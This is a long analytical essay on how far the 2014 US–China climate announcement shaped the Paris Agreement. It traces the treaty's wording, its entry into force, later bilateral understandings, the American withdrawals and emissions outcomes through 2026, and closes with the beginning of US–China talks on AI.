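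The United States also used the Major Economies Forum, whose 17 members produced roughly three-quarters of world emissions. Ministers usually met three or four times a year to discuss the hardest issues without negotiating text. Stern thought even the size of the table mattered. At one meeting in Brussels, the hosts seated the ministers around a table so large that they needed microphones, and the conversation stopped.

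Countries could use these channels to prepare an agreement but not to adopt one. Under the consensus rule, Stern said, a chair might gavel through a decision over one country's protest, but not over the objections of three or four. Any compromise between large emitters therefore had to be acceptable to small states that had no stake in the bargain, and the six words had met that requirement at Lima.

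### From the September 2015 statement to the treaty

On 25 September, during Xi's state visit to Washington two months before the Paris conference, he and Obama issued the *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015). The 2014 announcement had mostly concerned the two countries' own emissions, but this time the presidents also described what the treaty should contain. *Key Takeaways from Today's U.S.-China Climate Announcement*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS and co-written by an analyst who had recently left Obama's National Security Council, called these passages "potential diplomatic landing zones" for the most disputed issues.

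Several of them have close counterparts in the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*:

| Subject | US–China text | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The 1992 principle | An agreement that "reflects" it, "in light of different national circumstances" (November 2014) | Article 2.2: parties will implement the agreement "to reflect" it, "in the light of different national circumstances" |
| Purpose of reporting and review | "to build mutual trust and confidence and promote effective implementation" (September 2015) | Article 13.1: "to build mutual trust and confidence and to promote effective implementation" |
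| Easier reporting rules | "flexibility to those developing countries that need it in light of their capacities" (September 2015) | Article 13.2: flexibility "to those developing country Parties that need it in the light of their capacities" |
| Money from countries outside the developed group | "encourage such support by other countries willing to do so" (September 2015) | Article 9.2: other parties "are encouraged to provide or continue to provide such support voluntarily" |
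| Long-term plans | "formulating and making available mid-century strategies" (September 2015) | Article 4.19: parties "should strive to formulate and communicate" long-term low-emission strategies |

The two governments may have taken the similar wording from the UN drafts, which their negotiators spent the same year working on. Either way, both presidents had publicly accepted these terms before the conference began.

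#### The principle

The verb mattered more than the change in the first row from "in light of" to "in the light of", which made no difference to the meaning. A draft of 9 December, which Open Knowledge Foundation Labs (2015) put online, had the parties implementing the agreement "in accordance with" the principle. Three days later they adopted "to reflect", the verb that Obama and Xi had used. This gave countries more room to decide how to apply the principle than "in accordance with", which would have made it easier to accuse them of breaching it.

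The announcement's phrase "in light of different national circumstances" appears in five places in the Paris Agreement, with "the" added before "light". In four of them it qualifies the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities. In Article 4.4 it stands alone and has its clearest practical effect. Under that article, developed countries should keep taking the lead with absolute emission cuts across their whole economies, and developing countries are encouraged to move "over time" towards economy-wide targets of their own. The article keeps the two groups, but it puts developing countries on a path towards the kind of target that only rich countries had under the Kyoto Protocol, at a speed that depends on each country's circumstances.

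#### Reporting and review

China and the United States had fought at Copenhagen over who could check China's climate actions. Under Article 13 of the Paris Agreement, every party must regularly submit an inventory of its emissions and the information needed to track progress towards its target. Experts review the reports, and other governments then discuss them with the country concerned. These duties are legally binding, although the targets are not. According to Stern, some countries had wanted about four lines on reporting and review, with the details left for later. The Americans held out for about two pages, so that whoever wrote the detailed rules would have less room to weaken them.

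In return, developing countries got a requirement that the system operate in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner, respectful of national sovereignty", which met the objection China had raised at Copenhagen. They also got the flexibility that Obama and Xi had endorsed, which might, for instance, let a poor country with few statisticians submit less detailed figures.

The words "that need it" limit the flexibility to developing countries that lack capacity. Without them, any developing country, including China, could claim easier rules. But the parties wrote no test of need, and Stern later argued that they would probably never agree on one. Each country decides for itself whether it qualifies, and only its reputation and some practical safeguards deter a false claim. By 2018, when governments were negotiating the detailed rules, Stern was warning against attempts to extend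 the flexibility to all developing countries. The September wording had allowed both sides to accept one reporting system at Paris, but it left the scope of the exceptions in dispute.

#### Different lines for different subjects

In their other sentence on the division between rich and poor countries, the presidents considered that "differentiation should be reflected in relevant elements of the agreement in an appropriate manner". The wording is vague, but the plural "elements" is important because it suggested that negotiators could treat each subject separately. Under Kyoto, a country's group had determined nearly all its obligations. Now negotiators could divide countries differently on each subject, or not at all. The White House's *The United States and China Issue Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015) interprets the sentence this way, as differentiation "in a manner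 appropriate to each individual element".

The treaty follows this pattern. Each country sets its own emissions target, so there are as many positions as countries. Reporting rules bind everyone, with exceptions that depend on capacity. The least developed countries and small island states, 85 in all by Stern's count, get more lenient treatment on several subjects. The old division remains almost unchanged for finance, since under Article 9.1 developed countries "shall provide" money and others need not. Grist's *Obama and Xi unveil shiny new U.S.-China climate deal* concluded in September that the two governments had replaced the two groups with a spectrum. That was a good forecast for emissions and reporting, but it was wrong for finance.

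Biniaz (2017), in *I Beg to Differ*, compared the Paris Agreement with the 2016 deals on HFCs and international aviation emissions, and found that negotiators had greatly widened the range of ways to treat countries differently. She traced their choices to logic, fairness, limited capacity and negotiating leverage. Because leverage played a part, some distinctions between countries were not the ones a neutral judge would have drawn.

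#### China's money

Xi announced in Washington that China would provide 20 billion yuan, about $3.1 billion, for a China South-South Climate Cooperation Fund to help other developing countries. The United States had pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, a UN-backed fund with the same purpose. CSIS expected China's pledge to turn the country from a net recipient of climate money into a net donor, though Beijing had not specified which projects would qualify or whether it would give grants or loans.

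The convention put the duty to pay on rich countries, and China did not want to take on that duty. Under the label "South-South", which diplomats use for aid between developing countries, it could match the American sum while remaining a developing country, and it would run the fund itself. Article 9.2 of the Paris Agreement similarly encourages countries outside the developed group to give, but giving does not place them under an obligation. Rich countries could now answer the complaint that they alone paid, but they gained no right to demand anything from Beijing.

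### The last days at Paris

At the final preparatory session, in late October 2015, a new draft angered developing countries, and the G77 united most of them against what the United States and the European Union wanted. The island states and other poor countries that favoured a strong agreement stayed quiet. Stern then worked with the Europeans and with Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, to rebuild the European Union's older alliance with these countries, which became known in Paris as the High Ambition Coalition. Stern was sure that well over 100 countries had joined by the end.

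China was not in the coalition. *Paris deal took teamwork*, a China Daily report (Pan and Lan, 2015), quotes Xie Zhenhua as saying that his delegation knew about it but "didn't mind and didn't participate". The coalition's members were calling for a goal of 1.5 degrees, new targets every five years and strict transparency. Xie said that many countries, including some in the coalition, could not meet such goals, "so it's purely a show". Stern denied that the coalition was meant to isolate China. The United States had agreed with China on the legal form and the division between countries, but it pressed for stronger goals alongside the islands and the Europeans.

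Obama and Xi met on the first day of the conference, and their negotiators stayed in close contact to the end. Xie said that the two sides "strengthened communications" during the final stalemate, on instructions from their leaders. He and Stern both spoke within two weeks of the conference, when each government wanted to advertise the partnership, so their general praise of it is weak evidence that it helped. The best-documented example of help concerned one verb and came in the last few hours.

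On the afternoon of Saturday 12 December, the French circulated the final draft. In Article 4.4, Stern found that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets. Every earlier draft had used "should", and he had gone over the paragraph with Fabius. In a treaty, "shall" creates a legal obligation and "should" does not. The new wording would have bound rich countries, but not developing ones, to emissions targets, which was the arrangement the Senate had opposed in 1997. Obama planned to join without asking for the Senate's consent, which he could not have done with that wording in the text.

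Fabius had not known about the change, and the French drafting team had not noticed it. But some delegates suspected an American trick, and others began working out what they could get in return for agreeing to drop the word. American, French and Chinese delegates spent about 90 minutes explaining that it was a mistake. The chairman's officials then corrected it as a technical error, and the parties adopted the agreement that evening.

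Su Wei, China's chief negotiator, told China Daily that developing countries had preferred "shall". China could have insisted on the word or asked for something in return for dropping it, but instead it helped the Americans remove it. China had its own reasons, because the treaty gave it much of what it wanted and would have been worth far less without the United States. Still, Stern had described the two delegations as "completely joined at the hip" on this paragraph, and Beijing acted that way here even though it lost some standing with its usual allies. Su thought that even a minor technical issue could have upset the balance at that point.

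### Bringing the agreement into force

Adoption settled the text but did not bind any government. To join, each had to deposit a formal document with the United Nations after getting any approval its own law required. Under Article 21, the agreement would enter into force on the thirtieth day after at least 55 parties, together accounting for at least 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions, had joined.

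The first condition prevented a few large emitters from bringing the treaty into force by themselves, and the second prevented many small countries from doing so. To avoid a dispute over the percentages, the parties agreed to use the latest emissions figures that each government had reported to the UN by the day they adopted the agreement. By these figures, China produced about 20% of world emissions and the United States about 18%. China's share is well below the nearly 30% that Legal Planet gave for 2015, largely because the last total that Beijing had reported to the UN was for 2005.

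On 31 March 2016 Obama and Xi issued a third joint statement. They promised to sign the Paris Agreement on 22 April, the day it opened for signature, and to join it as early as possible that year. On 3 September, in Hangzhou for a meeting of the G20 group of large economies, they handed their documents for joining to the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon. In the White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016), the two presidents called on all other parties to join and said they expected the agreement to take effect that year. They also committed their governments to an HFC amendment and backed a market-based scheme for aviation emissions, which both expected to join early.

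The two countries supplied only 2 of the 55 parties the treaty needed, but 38 (20 + 18) of the 55 percentage points of world emissions, or 69% of the emissions condition. After 3 September, countries with another 17 points still had to join, a little over a quarter of the remaining 62% of emissions. If both China and the United States had stayed out, countries with nearly 89% of the remaining emissions (55 ÷ 62) would have had to join. Russia, with about 7.5% of world emissions, could then have delayed the treaty alone by not joining, and India and Japan, with about 4% each, could have done so together. If only the United States had stayed out, the required share would have been 67% (55 ÷ 82), which was demanding but possible.

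So neither country on its own could have blocked the agreement from entering into force, but together they nearly could have. C2ES's *The enduring power of US-China climate leadership* observed that by joining on the same day, they also gave up the old excuse that the other was not acting.

The remaining countries needed to bring the agreement into force joined within five weeks of the Hangzhou ceremony. Before the ceremony, 24 mostly small countries with about 1% of global emissions between them had joined, so the United States and China brought the total to 26 parties and 39% of emissions. Another 31 countries, including Brazil and Mexico, joined at a UN event in New York on 21 September. With a few others that had joined separately that month, the total reached 60 parties and about 48%, which met the 55-party condition but was seven points short of the required 55% of emissions. India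 added about four points on 2 October, and the European Union, several of its member states and Canada took the total past 55% on 5 October. The Paris Agreement entered into force thirty days later, on 4 November 2016.

The Paris Agreement entered into force less than eleven months after its adoption. Until the end of the Paris conference, negotiators had assumed that it would not take effect before 2020 and had designed many of its provisions with that date in mind, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Paris Agreement at Three Years Old*. The treaty therefore took effect before governments had written the detailed rules for reporting and review, which they were still arguing over two years later.

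The speed also had a political purpose. Americans would elect Obama's successor on 8 November 2016, four days after the agreement took effect. Under Article 28, a party must wait three years after the agreement enters into force for it before giving notice of withdrawal, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after that notice. A president who wanted to leave therefore could not complete the process under the treaty's terms before 4 November 2020.

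## 2016–2026: how much credit the bilateral deal deserves

Around the end of 2024, Todd Stern told NewsChina that he had always thought the joint announcement was "the single most important event" in pushing the Paris Agreement forward. That claim can now be weighed against the agreement's other causes, several later US–China climate understandings, two American withdrawals, and emissions data for 2025, the target year of the American pledge.

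### The claim and the people who make it

Stern thinks the announcement worked mainly by giving other governments confidence. They had been trying since 1995 to agree on something more specific than the 1992 convention, and most doubted that Paris would succeed. Then the leaders of the two opposing camps surprised them by appearing together. Stern said in the Brookings conversation that delegates from developed and developing countries had told him their reaction was "this deal's going to happen". He also thinks the two published targets prompted other governments to produce theirs.

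Shortly before the Paris conference, Belis, Joffe and colleagues (2015), in *China, the United States and the European Union*, set out a theoretical reason to expect such an effect. Each government would rather wait until it knows that others will act. While the two largest emitters seemed to be drifting, "it was easy for others to temporize". Once both had moved, other governments could no longer use them as an excuse. Belis and colleagues also noted that governments do not always like to admit that others influenced them, so the effect is hard to prove or disprove from official statements.

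Most of the testimony comes from people with a stake in the answer. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, called the announcement a "powerful signal to other countries" in 2015, but its founder, John Podesta, had negotiated the announcement. The head of the UN climate secretariat and the French climate envoy both said it had helped the prospects for Paris. They are better witnesses because they had not negotiated the announcement, but it was their job to make Paris succeed. The secretariat also published its comment on the day of the announcement, so the comment could only be a prediction.

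The claim that the announcement gave Paris its design is weak. At Warsaw, a year before Obama and Xi spoke, the parties had already invited every country to prepare a national contribution, so the two presidents were using an existing model. Beijing Review (2014) suggested that their non-binding pledge might be a model for the global agreement, and reported the view that the two countries could use the same approach on terrorism and trade.

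### Multiple bilateralism

Belis and colleagues saw the US–China deal as one of several "multiple bilateralisms" that linked China, the United States and the European Union after Copenhagen, rather than as a single decisive event. Schunz (2021), in *The European Union's Strategic Turn in Climate Diplomacy*, defines multiple bilateralism as a strategy of maintaining several two-party relationships in parallel within a multilateral negotiation. A government that follows it talks to each partner with that partner's other dealings and the talks among all states in mind.

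Schunz divides this into a cooperative form, in which two governments look for common ground that they can both defend in the wider talks, and a confrontational form, in which one challenges the other to stop it from obstructing them. He distinguishes both from one-way bilateralism, in which a government simply tries to get another to adopt its policy. A government can use the cooperative and confrontational forms at once. American diplomacy towards China in 2015 fits both, since Obama agreed on treaty terms with Xi in September and his negotiators joined a coalition in December that demanded more than China wanted.

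Schunz focuses on the European Union. Until Copenhagen, the EU had mostly tried to lead by example, adopting strict rules at home and calling for a similar binding global regime. Afterwards it put more effort into direct relations with China, the United States and India and became more flexible about the outcome of the negotiations. Schunz argues that this change helped the large emitters' positions converge at Paris.

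Belis and colleagues describe the EU's climate work with China. In the later 2000s the EU was the largest buyer of the carbon credits created under the Kyoto Protocol, and China was the largest seller. The EU then put five million euros into a project to build Chinese expertise in emissions trading, and China opened seven trial carbon markets in 2013 and 2014. The EU and China issued a joint climate statement at a summit in June 2015. China published its formal target a day later, on 30 June, while Premier Li Keqiang was visiting the French president. The filing contained both goals from the 2014 announcement with the United States and a new one, a cut of 60 to 65% in carbon dioxide per unit of GDP between 2005 and 2030.

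*Climate Diplomacy and the Rise of 'Multiple Bilateralism'* (Belis and others, 2018) compares how China, India and the EU behaved before the Copenhagen and Paris conferences. It finds a clear shift to multiple bilateralism, especially by China and the EU, and concludes that this "contributed positively" to the Paris Agreement. That modest conclusion is as strong as the method allows, because the paper compares only one failed conference with one successful one, and many other things changed between them.

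If this account is right, Stern gives the US–China channel somewhat too much credit, because some of the convergence he attributes to it came through other channels. But the US–China channel connected the two governments furthest apart on the question that had blocked the talks, so a compromise between them mattered more than one between, say, China and France.

### Other causes of the Paris Agreement

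The earlier UN decisions seem to have shaped the agreement most. At Durban in 2011, the parties agreed that the new treaty would apply to everyone and be finished in 2015. Stern said this ruled out bargaining over each other's targets, as the United States, Japan and the EU had done at Kyoto, because nobody could run such a negotiation among 195 countries. Nationally chosen targets were the obvious alternative. The EU, rather than the United States, was the main force behind the Durban decision. It assembled the coalition of island states, poorer countries and some Latin American governments that won it, while the Americans, by Stern's account, were "on the margins" and focused mostly on China, India, Brazil and South Africa.

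European Union leaders also acted before the Beijing announcement, agreeing in October 2014 to cut emissions by at least 40% by 2030. American and Chinese officials had kept their talks secret, so the Europeans presumably chose this figure without knowing what the two countries would announce a few weeks later. Belis and colleagues considered it, by some measures, the most significant of the three targets.

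French diplomacy mattered most in 2015. According to Stern, the French kept pushing for an ambitious agreement while a group of countries wanted a much more minimal one. He thought this made "a really big difference", particularly because a new country takes over the presidency of the talks each year and has little time to learn how to run them. The High Ambition Coalition also put pressure on those countries, with demands such as a goal of 1.5 degrees, which was stricter than the two degrees Obama and Xi had mentioned in Beijing. Much of the treaty's ambition came from the French and the coalition, while the Americans and Chinese contributed much of its compromise over who must do what.

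Solar panels and wind turbines also became far cheaper between Copenhagen and Paris, which lowered the cost of nearly every pledge, including China's goal for non-fossil energy. Falling prices would have let governments offer more in 2015 than in 2009 even without the US–China announcement. But they are a poor explanation for the legal bargain over issues such as whether China should report its emissions under the same rules as Germany.

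China had domestic reasons for its pledge, such as smog, but the negotiation seems to have influenced it too. Belis and colleagues cite a September 2014 interview in which Li Junfeng, the head of a Chinese government climate centre, told the New York Times that his team had prepared several options and that China would choose among them according to the "perceived stringency" of the American plans. Wang and Bland's *Four lessons from 30 years of US-China climate cooperation* describes a "virtuous circle" in which each country's domestic measures made it easier for the other to promise more. They add that the circle can also run backwards, as later years showed.

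### Paris without the announcement

If Obama and Xi had made no joint announcement, governments would probably still have adopted an agreement in Paris under which every country set its own target. The mandate, the deadline, the invitation to file targets and the European offer were already in place.

China would probably have offered a peak year without the deal too. China Focus' *US and China's Historic Joint-Commitment on Climate Change* explained in 2014 that Beijing held that its actual commitments belonged under the UN convention, not in a deal with Washington. Chinese officials had told the Americans that summer that something might be possible in 2015. Duck of Minerva noted that China had said publicly at the UN summit in September 2014 that it would announce a peak, and that the joint announcement added only the date. The September statement is weaker evidence than it seems, because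 Xi had already decided to make the deal with Obama and the two governments had been discussing it for seven months. Still, other governments learned of China's target from the joint announcement about seven months before China formally filed it.

The timing of the announcement mattered at Lima, where the parties used its sentence on differentiated responsibilities to get past their dispute. Without that sentence, they might have found other vague wording, as they had at Durban, or carried the argument into 2015. Even with the formula agreed, the old division between developed and developing countries easily resurfaced at the preparatory session in October 2015. An agreement reached without the formula would probably have been thinner, with weaker common rules on reporting and more of the 1992 convention's country lists left in it. Outright failure would also have been more likely, though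 nobody can say by how much.

Copenhagen suggests that a deal between the two largest emitters is not enough. In 2009 the United States and China also published targets shortly before the conference, and their leaders settled a text together, but it failed in the closing session. In 2014 the two governments published their targets thirteen months before the Paris conference, had already compromised on the principle that divided the camps, and were working towards a treaty that everyone had agreed to negotiate.

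The bilateral deal more clearly deserves credit for what happened after Paris. According to China-US Focus, the three joint statements of 2014 to 2016 contributed significantly to the agreement's early entry into force. The emissions figures support this, since the two countries supplied 38 of the 55 percentage points that the treaty needed. Both also joined before the American election. If Obama had left office without joining, Donald Trump could have stayed out without giving notice.

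The announcement was probably the most useful diplomatic step of those two years, and it improved both the odds of an agreement in Paris and its terms. But others had already set up the negotiation, so saying that the announcement unlocked Paris overstates its role.

### HFCs, Glasgow and Sunnylands

The United States and China made other climate understandings before and after 2014, each with a wider negotiation in mind. They are a rough test of whether 2014 was a lucky case.

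#### HFCs

The 2013 understanding on HFCs, the refrigerant gases, led to the strongest legal result. Stern told Georgetown University that it was the biggest product of the first Obama–Xi meeting, and that the presidents followed it with another short agreement at the G20 that September. In October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted an amendment that phases HFCs down on binding schedules. Developed countries began their cuts in 2019. China and most other developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024, while India and several other hot countries have until 2028.

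Here too the two governments joined an effort that others had begun. Island states had proposed controlling HFCs under the protocol in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico had made a similar proposal. The 2013 understanding secured the support of China, the largest producer, but not of India, which held out longer and won its own schedule. The agreement between Washington and Beijing removed one large obstacle, but three more years of bargaining followed.

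Kigali also answered the US Senate's old objection, because it imposed limits on developing countries by fixed dates, although later than those for developed countries. The Senate approved it in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27. Support from American manufacturers of cooling equipment helped a great deal, so the vote is weak evidence of how senators would treat a binding limit on carbon dioxide.

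#### Glasgow

The Joint Glasgow Declaration, which the two governments issued in November 2021 during the UN climate conference COP26, was less successful. They agreed to set up a working group on climate action in the 2020s, covering subjects including methane, the energy transition and deforestation. Two years later, in their Sunnylands statement, they were still deciding to "operationalize" it.

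The declaration may also have contributed to weaker language on coal at the conference, which campaigners disliked. In it, China had promised to "phase down" its coal consumption in the second half of the decade. On the last day in Glasgow, India, with Chinese support, got the parties to replace "phase-out" with "phase-down" in the sentence on coal power. India had its own reasons and might have insisted anyway, but the weaker verb was easier to defend because the United States had accepted it from China three days earlier. When two large states agree in advance on what they can accept, other governments may treat that as the most they need to do.

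#### Sunnylands and COP28

John Kerry, by then the American climate envoy, and Xie Zhenhua returned to Sunnylands in November 2023. They issued their statement about two weeks before COP28 opened in Dubai, where governments were to carry out the first global stocktake, the five-yearly review under the Paris Agreement. In the *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (USC US-China Institute, 2023), they backed the effort to triple the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030. They wanted the stocktake decision to "send signals" on renewables and on coal, oil and gas, and to encourage countries to file 2035 targets covering the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. They promised to file such targets themselves.

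Wang and Bland credit Kerry and Xie with getting some of this language into the Dubai decision. The clearest example is the sentence in which the parties encouraged one another to file economy-wide 2035 targets covering all gases. The decision also includes the promise to triple renewables, but the G20 had endorsed that idea first, as Kerry and Xie acknowledged. On fossil fuels, the United States and China had said only that they would speed up renewables to replace coal, oil and gas in power generation. A wider group of countries won the decision's most famous phrase, the call for "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems", in Dubai after long argument with oil exporters.

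China kept the promise about 2035 targets after its climate cooperation with the United States had ended. Its 2014 pledge had covered only carbon dioxide. In September 2025, while the United States was withdrawing from the Paris Agreement, Xi announced that China would cut its economy-wide net emissions of all greenhouse gases to 7 to 10% below peak levels by 2035. The size of the cut disappointed many observers, but the target took the form that Kerry and Xie had agreed on.

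Stern thought the most important part of the Sunnylands text concerned methane, which warms the climate around 80 times as strongly as carbon dioxide but soon leaves the atmosphere. The two countries agreed to prepare methane targets for their 2035 filings. Stern did not think China had done enough about methane, and he expected little from Washington under Trump.

### Two withdrawals and a suspension

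Five days after the Paris conference, an audience member asked Stern what would happen if a Republican such as Trump became president. Stern replied that administrations of both parties had normally respected their predecessors' agreements. He said walking away would do the country so much damage that he would be "stunned" to see it.

Trump announced the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 1 June 2017, less than eighteen months after it was adopted. Because of the waiting periods in Article 28, the withdrawal took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. Joe Biden brought the country back in February 2021. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he ordered a second withdrawal. The three-year waiting period had already run out, so the United States left after one year, in January 2026. That month he also decided to leave the UNFCCC, which requires a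 year's notice too.

Leaving the convention is a more serious step than leaving the Paris Agreement. A president can join the agreement without the Senate, as Obama and Biden did, but only if the US is a party to the convention. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin it under that approval or would need a new vote.

These exits were easy because Obama had kept the Senate out of both the 2014 pledge and the treaty, so a successor could undo both on his own authority. In 2014 David Victor wondered whether the deal was an Obama agreement or an American one, and for much of the following decade it was an Obama agreement.

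The Paris Agreement survived the first US withdrawal. No other government followed the United States out in 2017, and the EU strengthened its direct relations with other large emitters in response, according to Schunz. But the withdrawal damaged Washington's credibility in Beijing. Wang and Bland report that when Kerry visited China in 2021 and 2023, Chinese negotiators brought it up as a cautionary tale.

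China also broke off cooperation once. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, Beijing suspended climate talks with the United States along with several military contacts, although the visit had nothing to do with emissions. Stern had spent years presenting climate to Xie as a positive part of the relationship that would be kept separate from their governments' other quarrels. For most of Obama's second term it was, despite disputes over the South China Sea and cyber theft. By 2022, climate cooperation was something Beijing could withhold to show displeasure. Xi and Biden met in Bali that November, and Kerry and Xie resumed formal talks in Beijing the following July.

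The global talks continued in the meantime. At the 2022 conference in Sharm el-Sheikh, three months after the suspension began, the parties adopted an implementation plan and agreed to set up a fund for countries harmed by climate disasters. Governments apparently need an understanding between Washington and Beijing less once a treaty exists than while they are writing it.

### COP30 and COP31 without Washington

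The United States sent no delegation to either of the two most recent conferences. At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, governments adopted an overall decision that included a commitment to triple the money for adapting to climate change by 2035. But at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, a year later, they could not agree on an overall decision, the first such failure since Copenhagen, according to Olive Oil Times' *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*.

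The Turkish and Australian officials who ran the conference had proposed an "Antalya pact" that did not mention fossil fuels but referred to carbon capture, which critics feared would be used to justify more drilling. The EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected it. Russia and a group of 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia were the main opponents of any explicit mention of fossil fuels. The Saudi negotiator argued that Arab nations had produced less than 2% of historical emissions and that rich industrial countries should carry most of the burden, an argument developing countries had made in 1992. The talks ran almost 50 hours over time, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

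In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the collapse on the EU, which they say threatened to walk out. Many developing countries were ready to accept the pact, although they were unhappy with what it offered on finance. The EU's supporters reply that it stopped a bad deal. The EU's position had hardened since Belém, where it accepted a decision that also left out any explicit mention of fossil fuels.

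American absence cannot by itself explain the failure, since the Americans were absent from Belém too. A Trump delegation would hardly have argued for stronger language on fossil fuels, so its presence might have made agreement harder. The talks no longer had the kind of preparation that Kerry and Xie did before Dubai, when the largest developed and the largest developing emitter told everyone in advance what they could both accept on coal, oil and gas. That might have helped in Antalya, but it would not have bound Saudi Arabia or Russia, and the main dispute was between them and Europe.

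The damage was also limited. Governments adopted many separate decisions, on subjects from adaptation plans to technology. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that, outside the negotiations, around 80 countries signed up to a goal of getting 35% of the world's final energy from electricity by 2035. The Paris Agreement, with its national targets and reports, remains in force and does not need a new political statement each year. It is more worrying for pledge and review that the items left unfinished included guidance on what national targets should contain, which the parties put off to the next conference.

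The UN Environment Programme now expects 2.8 degrees of warming this century under current policies. Climate Action Tracker's comparable estimate in 2014 was 3.6 degrees. The two groups use different methods, so the difference only roughly measures the change, and cheap renewable energy accounts for an unknown part of it.

### Whether the two countries kept their pledges

The United States missed Obama's target of cutting emissions to 26 to 28% below their 2005 level by 2025. *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025* (Gaffney and King, 2026) puts them at 18% below, after a 2.4% rise that year. Emissions were therefore 11 to 14% higher than the pledge allowed, and roughly at the level Obama had promised for 2020.

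Trump's return to office did not cause the United States to miss its 2025 target. Gaffney and King, of the research firm Rhodium Group, found that his new policies had not meaningfully affected emissions by 2025. They attribute that year's rise mostly to a cold winter and to growing demand for electricity, some of it from data centres, which power companies met partly by burning 13% more coal. Without the rise, emissions would still have been only about 20% below the 2005 level. The shortfall had built up over the decade. The Supreme Court suspended Obama's power-plant rules in February 2016, and they never took effect.

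Rhodium Group's *Taking Stock 2026* (2026) projects that US emissions will be 26 to 29% below the 2005 level in 2030, so the United States should reach the pledged range about five years after the deadline. Its progress may become harder to check, because the federal government has moved to stop collecting much of its emissions data. The government released its inventory for 2023 only after a request under the Freedom of Information Act, and Gaffney and King doubt that this administration will publish another. Pledge and review depends on governments reporting their emissions, and the United States, which fought hardest for common reporting rules at Paris, may stop reporting its own.

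China's two pledges do not fall due until 2030, but it is close to keeping both. By official figures, non-fossil sources supplied just under 20% of its energy in 2024, against a goal of around 20% by 2030, and the share has been rising by more than half a percentage point a year. Independent estimates show its carbon dioxide emissions roughly flat in 2024 and 2025. Emissions may have peaked several years early, but they have paused before and then grown again, so only a sustained fall would confirm a peak.

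American critics in 2014 expected the reverse, with the United States paying heavily to meet its target while China waited until 2030. Part of the explanation is that China promised something near what it already intended, while the American target was, as Stern said, a stretch. China also wrote its goals into successive five-year plans and had the same leader throughout. Since Obama, the United States has gone from Trump to Biden and back to Trump, two presidents with opposing climate policies.

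### When the bilateral route worked

The US–China climate understandings are too few, and too alike, to prove a general rule. Democratic presidents made all of them, and Xie worked on every one and Kerry on nearly all. Wang and Bland consider personal relationships between negotiators one of the main reasons for the successes. Still, comparing the cases, including the failures, suggests several conditions that made a US–China deal useful to other countries.

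- Other governments had already set up a place for the result to go. The 2014 targets fed into the treaty talks launched at Durban, the HFC understanding into the Montreal Protocol, and the Sunnylands text into the stocktake. In no case did the two countries first agree between themselves and then build the wider forum.

- The United States and China led the opposing sides of the dispute. In 2014 the main quarrel was over the duties of developed and developing countries, and a compromise between the leading member of each group covered most of the distance. In Antalya the quarrel over fossil fuels set Europe and the islands against oil exporters, and no US–China text could have bridged it.

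- Other states had time to respond and were free to choose what they would do themselves. They had thirteen months between Beijing and Paris, and nobody asked them to sign what Obama and Xi had written. At Copenhagen they had an hour to accept a text that others had negotiated.

- Each government wanted the policy for reasons of its own. Smog and economic reform gave Chinese leaders grounds to limit coal whatever Washington did. Obama had his power-plant rules. Where the home support later collapsed, as it did in the United States, so did the performance.

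- The leaders protected the subject from their other disputes. That took regular meetings and direct attention from both presidents between 2013 and 2016. It failed in 2022, and only a meeting between the presidents restored it.

- Outsiders could see roughly whether each country was keeping its word. Researchers can estimate carbon dioxide emissions from fuel and electricity statistics, which is how Rhodium Group could report the American shortfall without the government's help. Neither country had to inspect the other.

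- The wider agreement did not depend on both countries staying in it. The Paris Agreement needed American emissions to enter into force early, but it has no rule that ends it if a large member leaves, and so it continued through two American withdrawals.

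## 2023–2026: what Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI

The United States and China first agreed to talk about artificial intelligence in November 2023, the month in which Kerry and Xie issued the Sunnylands statement on climate. Both governments had just signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on managing the "catastrophic" risks of AI. That month, in *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*, Sim reported a foreign policy expert's view that AI and climate change could become "new ballast stones" between Beijing and Washington.

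Chinese officials had long called trade the ballast of the relationship, the weight that keeps a ship steady, and the expert hoped cooperation on AI would steady relations too. The 2014 climate announcement encourages a different hope, that agreement between the two countries would help others to agree. A government that values talks mainly because they calm relations may care more about holding them than about what they produce. It can also cancel them to show anger, as Beijing did with the climate talks in August 2022.

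Beijing seems to have approached the AI talks partly in this spirit. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter article on Chinese technology policy, compares China's view of the first round, in 2024, with its view of the earlier climate dialogues. In its account, Beijing saw the talks as both a technical discussion and a "cooperation pillar" of the whole relationship, nearly the phrase Stern had used to Xie in 2009. The evidence is mostly who led the Chinese delegation, so it is only suggestive. But in September 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said something similar, calling exchanges on AI "integral to the vision of a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

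### Biden and Xi, 2023–2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI systems. They did not settle who would attend or what the talks should produce, and officials took six months to arrange the first meeting, in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), reports that the United States sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted towards politics and trade.

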